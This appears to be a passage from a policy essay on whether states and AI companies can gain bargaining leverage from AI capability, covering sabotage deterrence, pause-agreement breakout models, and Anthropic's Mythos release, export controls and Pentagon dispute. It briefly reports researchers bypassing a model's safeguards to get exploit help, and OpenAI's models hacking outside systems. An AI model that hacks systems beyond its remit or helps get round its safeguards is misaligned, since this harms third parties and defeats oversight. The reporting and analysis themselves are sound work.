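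MIRI thinks sabotage would be unreliable. Developers could restart a sabotaged training run from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI also reports on war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but continued. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay, and its rival would then have to threaten something much worse.

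AI Frontiers focuses more on the danger of mistakes. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it was trying to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts that governments could always tell who had carried out an attack.

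In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They think governments will be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI projects anyway, and that the right measures could make that temptation less dangerous. MIRI agrees that governments won't sit idle, but would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. Although this would delay some of AI's benefits, it is more practical if detection is the main problem.

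Experience with Iran partly answers MIRI's objection that sabotage only delays a program, because an attacker that can strike repeatedly may not need to end the program with the first attack. This probably does not apply to the two countries MAIM is mostly about, because both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

Data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the strikes disrupted banks and payment services for more than 24 hours. Brookings notes that an attacker can shut down a large cluster of computers by disabling its cooling or transformers. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* adds that companies can move their data but not their buildings,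 and that they have no air defences. An Iranian spokesman later threatened AI facilities in the Gulf if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants. Iran was using the threat to other people's data centres as leverage, which required no AI capability of its own.

A latent state would want its own capability to survive such an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals are meant to make conflict less likely, but the models of nuclear bargaining imply that a state that recovers quickly from strikes can also hold out for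 larger concessions.

### How quickly a state could resume after a halt

A state might be best able to bargain with AI latency under an agreement to halt development. It would have a capability it was visibly not using, and its rivals could lose a great deal if it resumed development. The closest AI equivalent of breakout time is the time the state would need to reach a dangerous system after leaving the agreement.

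Kokotajlo expects this time to shrink during a halt because countries will keep building data centres. He thinks that if an agreement collapsed, countries might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. A frozen centrifuge programme, by contrast, stays roughly the same.

Gan gives figures for this, which he calls illustrative. In his model, two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because it learns most of what it knows from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The table also shows Gan's figures for two equal countries, where one needs a lead equal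 to the first 12 months of full-speed progress.

| Months since the pause began | Time for a follower to catch up | Time for an equal rival to gain a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |

Neither country has done anything wrong by month 24, and the visible gap between them hasn't changed. But each has much less time to respond if the other cheats.

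Gan then asks how long the agreement could last. With his invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if it cheats, its rival catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If inspectors make an average of *m* discoveries per month and the rival has *w* months to respond, that chance is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

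Each country gains 1.5 from the deal and pays 27*m* for monitoring, so neither will accept a rate *m* above about 0.056. The deal fails when *w* falls below 6.9 months, which for the leader and follower happens about 19 months into the pause. The deal lasts nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and the two countries never reach one if it costs twice as much.

The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years. Gan's formula for equal countries gives the time to a decisive lead after *d* months as

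12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)).

After 60 months this comes to about 16 days, or about 2.4 months if computing power doubled only once a year. Neither figure is a prediction, but they show why the growth of data centres matters more to a long agreement than the lead either country had when it signed.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about secret cheating. It calculates that a country hiding the untraceable 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is compatible with Gan's result because Gan's follower secretly restarts its whole programme, which inspectors in monitored data centres would probably notice. Good monitoring could make a hidden programme very slow, but it would not slow a government that openly left the agreement and used all its chips.

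Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a country give four months' notice before openly withdrawing from an agreement. He reasons that an outsider might start building a large data centre, and members would need to be free to respond before it was finished. The fastest such project so far took about four months. Roughly a quarter of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods that short.

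A state could bargain during those four months. It could give notice, state its demands and withdraw the notice if others met them, much as North Korea suspended its exit from the NPT in 1993 after the United States agreed to talk. Each year of growth in computing power would make the threat more alarming, but it might also make the others less willing to wait. Under Finke's assumptions, the state would also have little reason to stay, since he expects the main penalty for a breach to be damage to its reputation.

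Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. This would put everyone roughly back where they started and remove most of the leverage a state gained by waiting. But each government would have to destroy its own most valuable equipment, or let others do so, just when trust had collapsed. Iran accepted a safer version of the idea in 2015 by shipping out its enriched uranium at the start of the agreement. Limiting the growth of data centres from the start would be closer to what Iran did, though it would give up more of AI's economic benefits.

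Scher and colleagues would rely more on enforcement. Their treaty would put nearly all advanced chips in monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Members would sanction violators and, if necessary, disrupt their work. This brings back the threat of preventive attack, with most of the world supporting the attackers.

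No such agreement exists, and supporters of the idea don't expect it to be easy. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They estimate about a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Whether middle powers could gain leverage together

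Most countries lack the capability to threaten a breakout in AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer but has some say over how companies use AI because of its market, regional influence or regulations. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train their own models but use too little computing power to count as frontier developers.

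Supporters of a joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre, want such countries to pool their money and build leading models together. The plans for a halt give them a good argument, though that isn't the plans' purpose. Under Plan A, the United States and China make the deal, and other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", because none of them can do much with AI alone. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of the same two powers but could admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", so a coalition with its own frontier model could reasonably ask for a seat.

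A coalition might gain a voice without a veto, as West Germany did when it joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

Ward-Jackson and McBride think competing at the frontier is too expensive for Europe. The nuclear cases also suggest that a country is most exposed while it is still building its capability, as South Korea found when American pressure ended its attempt to buy a reprocessing plant. A coalition would depend on the United States and its close partners for chips, and Washington could restrict the supply before the first model was ready. The members would also have to agree on when to release a model or hold it back, so a rival could weaken any threat by winning over one of them.

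Some middle powers already have leverage that doesn't depend on building an AI model. The Centre for Future Generations advises Europe to strengthen its position in the semiconductor industry, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Brookings warns that countries hosting American data centres may gain influence over the United States that would be hard to undo. Saudi Arabia bargained similarly when it used oil and arms purchases to seek enrichment technology. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, chipmakers would be affected whether or not they believed forecasts about superintelligence, and they could see at once when exports resumed.

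## Could an AI company bargain with a system it has not released?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and they sometimes finish one months before releasing it to the public. A company in that position has a more advanced kind of AI latency than a state that hopes to train a model in a crisis, because its system already exists. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was holding back a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. It asked for nothing in return, but its dealings with the US government that year give some idea of how a company that did ask would fare.

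### Three threats open to a company

A company could threaten to withhold a useful system, to release a dangerous one, or to move to another country. Only a threat to release a dangerous system resembles a state's threat to build a bomb.

Threatening to withhold a product is ordinary commercial bargaining. A customer that refuses the supplier's terms loses the product's advantage over the next best one and has the trouble of switching, while the supplier loses the sale. The threat is strong when nobody else makes the product, as with the Dutch chipmaking machines, and weak when a competitor's product is nearly as good.

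Suppose instead that a company threatened to release a powerful hacking model to the public unless the government dropped a planned regulation. The government could avoid the harm by giving in, but it would have to trust the company to keep the model closed. If the company published the model's weights, it could carry out the threat only once, since nobody can recall the copies. If it ran the model on its own servers, it could end the harm once the government gave in, much as Iran could reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the government could also shut down the servers.

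No company made a threat like this in the episodes described below. Executives who openly threatened to endanger the public would risk prosecution and lose customers, so a company would probably only hint at such a threat.

A company can also warn of a danger without threatening to cause it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in April that the company expected abilities like its new model's to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. A government might find that as worrying as a threat, but Anthropic wasn't offering to prevent it in exchange for anything.

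A threat to move abroad would worry a government that wants to keep the technology out of a rival's hands. But the company would have to move its staff and the model's weights and find enough chips abroad, and its government could obstruct all of this. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, even inside the country. A government that can do that could presumably also stop a company from sending its models overseas. A company might still have reason to move. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe.

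### What Anthropic gained by holding Mythos back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

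Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It called the effort Project Glasswing and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

Anthropic also found a way to prove what the model could do without helping attackers. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once a flaw was fixed, Anthropic could publish the details, and anyone could check them against the code. Outsiders usually struggle to judge an AI system they can't use, but a company with a hacking model can show them convincing evidence. If Anthropic had wanted to make a threat, others would have had good reason to believe the model was dangerous.

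Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. The company also gained early experience with large customers, a leading role in setting security standards, and a reason for officials to consult it. It was already discussing the model's abilities with the US government.

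Anthropic said that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, but it didn't offer to restrict or release the model in exchange for a concession from any government. By Volpe's definition, which requires a specific demand, this was not bargaining.

A demand would probably have achieved little anyway. Anthropic had already announced that it would hold the model back while it developed safeguards, and that it eventually wanted people to use models of that class widely, so nobody had a reason to offer it concessions for doing either.

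Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after a nine-week wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use. It had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from attacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

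TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic was then preparing for a possible stock market listing and calling for a synchronised global slowdown in frontier AI. That call was the nearest Anthropic came to offering restraint in return for something. It wanted the same restraint from other developers and would carry on as before if they refused, which makes the call closer to an arms control proposal than to North Korea's demand for oil and reactors.

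### Eighteen days under export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June, three days after the release, with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

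The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, at the price of blocking more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government:

- earlier access to its most advanced models, so that officials could test them before release
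- prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research.

Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic and the government were already doing, so not all were new concessions. This account also comes from Anthropic, and officials might describe the settlement differently. Still, the government got a stronger filter and more access, and Anthropic got permission to sell a product it had already launched.

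Washington had little reason to concede more, because export controls were a better option than the preventive strike in Spaniel's model. An order could stop the release at once without destroying anything. But it also cut off the companies and agencies that used Mythos 5 for defence, which may be why the government restored their access first.

Anthropic also argued that the danger was not unusual. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. A company has good reason to argue this when it wants to release a system, but it would have to argue the opposite to use the system as a threat. Iran had a similar difficulty when it called its enrichment peaceful while some of its officials hoped that others would fear it.

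### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a system already in use. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

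On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The designation also stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence work. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. That is usually what happens when a buyer and a supplier can't agree. By adding a penalty, the Pentagon made refusal much more damaging for Anthropic and for any company that might refuse later.

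So the compellence came from the government. Anthropic wanted to keep limits already in its contracts, while the Pentagon set a deadline and punished the company when the deadline passed. The pressure did not make Anthropic accept the term, but Anthropic did not get its limits respected either, because the Pentagon went to other suppliers.

Anthropic's ability to change Claude counted against it even though it had not threatened to use that ability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, noted in a memorandum that the company could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael said this made officials worry that Anthropic might disable the software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court's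 majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions.

A government that bombs a nuclear plant before a weapon exists reasons in much the same way. But in this case Anthropic's refusal of the contract term mattered as well as its capability, and the court treated that refusal as the Pentagon's main reason for acting.

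### Where the litigation stands

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 supply-chain security act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation in March 2026 | Refused in April to pause the designation |
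| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The designation was unconstitutional retaliation | The law does not require a bad motive |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The California judge, Rita Lin, called the Pentagon's case an "empty invocation of national security", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry association CCIA. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon. It did not dispute Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term.

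In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges thought Anthropic risked only a "relatively contained" financial loss, and they weighed that against the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war. Any company that tries to bargain with its own government over military AI is likely to face the same comparison.

In its October petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court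 takes the case and Anthropic wins, a company could refuse the government's terms and lose little more than the contract.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's current name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

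The companies made few concessions that they could not later reverse. In return, the government was content to let them police themselves for the time being. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

This somewhat resembles a state accepting inspections to avoid sanctions. But the reports contain no evidence that a company threatened to release anything or offered to hold a particular system back. The companies were also in a poor position to make demands, because the accord followed a series of safety failures, including OpenAI's models hacking outside systems. Such failures make a company's promise to control the danger harder to believe, even though they might strengthen its threats by making AI look more dangerous.

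Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, but its dispute with the Pentagon continued, and two weeks later it asked the same court to reconsider.

### What a company's promise would be worth

A company that threatened to release a dangerous system would face a problem that a state with centrifuges mostly does not, because a competitor might release something similar whatever the company did. As in the nuclear example, *r* and *p* are the chances that the company goes ahead if the government refuses and if it pays, and *D* is the government's loss. Let *q* be the chance that a competitor releases an equally dangerous system in the same period. If the competitor decides independently, and a second release does no further harm, the most the government would pay is

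(*r* − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *D*.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| The company's position | *r* | *p* | *q* | Most the government will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close, and its promise is firm | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80*D* |
| A competitor will probably catch up | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20*D* |
| A competitor will probably catch up, and investors want a release | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10*D* |

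The government could also ban the system. If a ban kept the system off the market as reliably as the company's promise and cost the government only 0.02*D*, the government would never pay more than 0.02*D* for the promise. A company within the government's jurisdiction can only challenge the ban in court or leave, whereas a foreign state can resist such an order by force.

*q* is probably high. Anthropic itself expected other developers to match Mythos Preview before long. Michael told reporters in September that the leading AI company changes every month, perhaps every week. He was exaggerating to make a point about relying on one supplier, but a company can't count on its lead lasting through a long negotiation.

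Investors push *p* up. Basu, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company worth that much has to sell its best models, so a government would doubt any promise to keep one closed for long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have seen the conflict. He said his company would delay its listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

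A company could make its promise more believable by letting outsiders examine its systems. Anthropic's offer of early government testing partly does this, as does the accord's use of outside evaluators. But the government also learns from such access when to intervene, which makes a ban more effective, much as inspections make a preventive strike more effective in Debs and Monteiro's model.

Anthropic wants the rules on releasing powerful models written into law and applied equally to all developers. Such a law would lower both *q* and *p*, since competitors would have to hold back too and investors could not reward a company for releasing when others did not. It would also leave the company with nothing to trade, because it would be offering only to obey the law.

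### How far the government depends on the company

The government needed Anthropic more than the designation suggests. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model before the dispute, and he called this a mistake. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, about a week after the original 180 days had run out. Replacing Claude was therefore slow but possible. Withdrawing it overnight would have hurt the Pentagon badly in February but very little in October.

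Michael also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the limits of the Pentagon's own platform, so the remark isn't evidence that the replacement models are worse.

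Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing its products. The White House's cyber office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department dealt with the company that spring over the security of advanced models, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was still not entirely aligned on the company in September. Anthropic seems to have had the most influence in cyberdefence, where it claimed its model was better than any other, and the least in general military work, where the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI.

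The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because competitors were willing to supply it. If they had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits or use weaker models. The ruling could discourage such a refusal. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.
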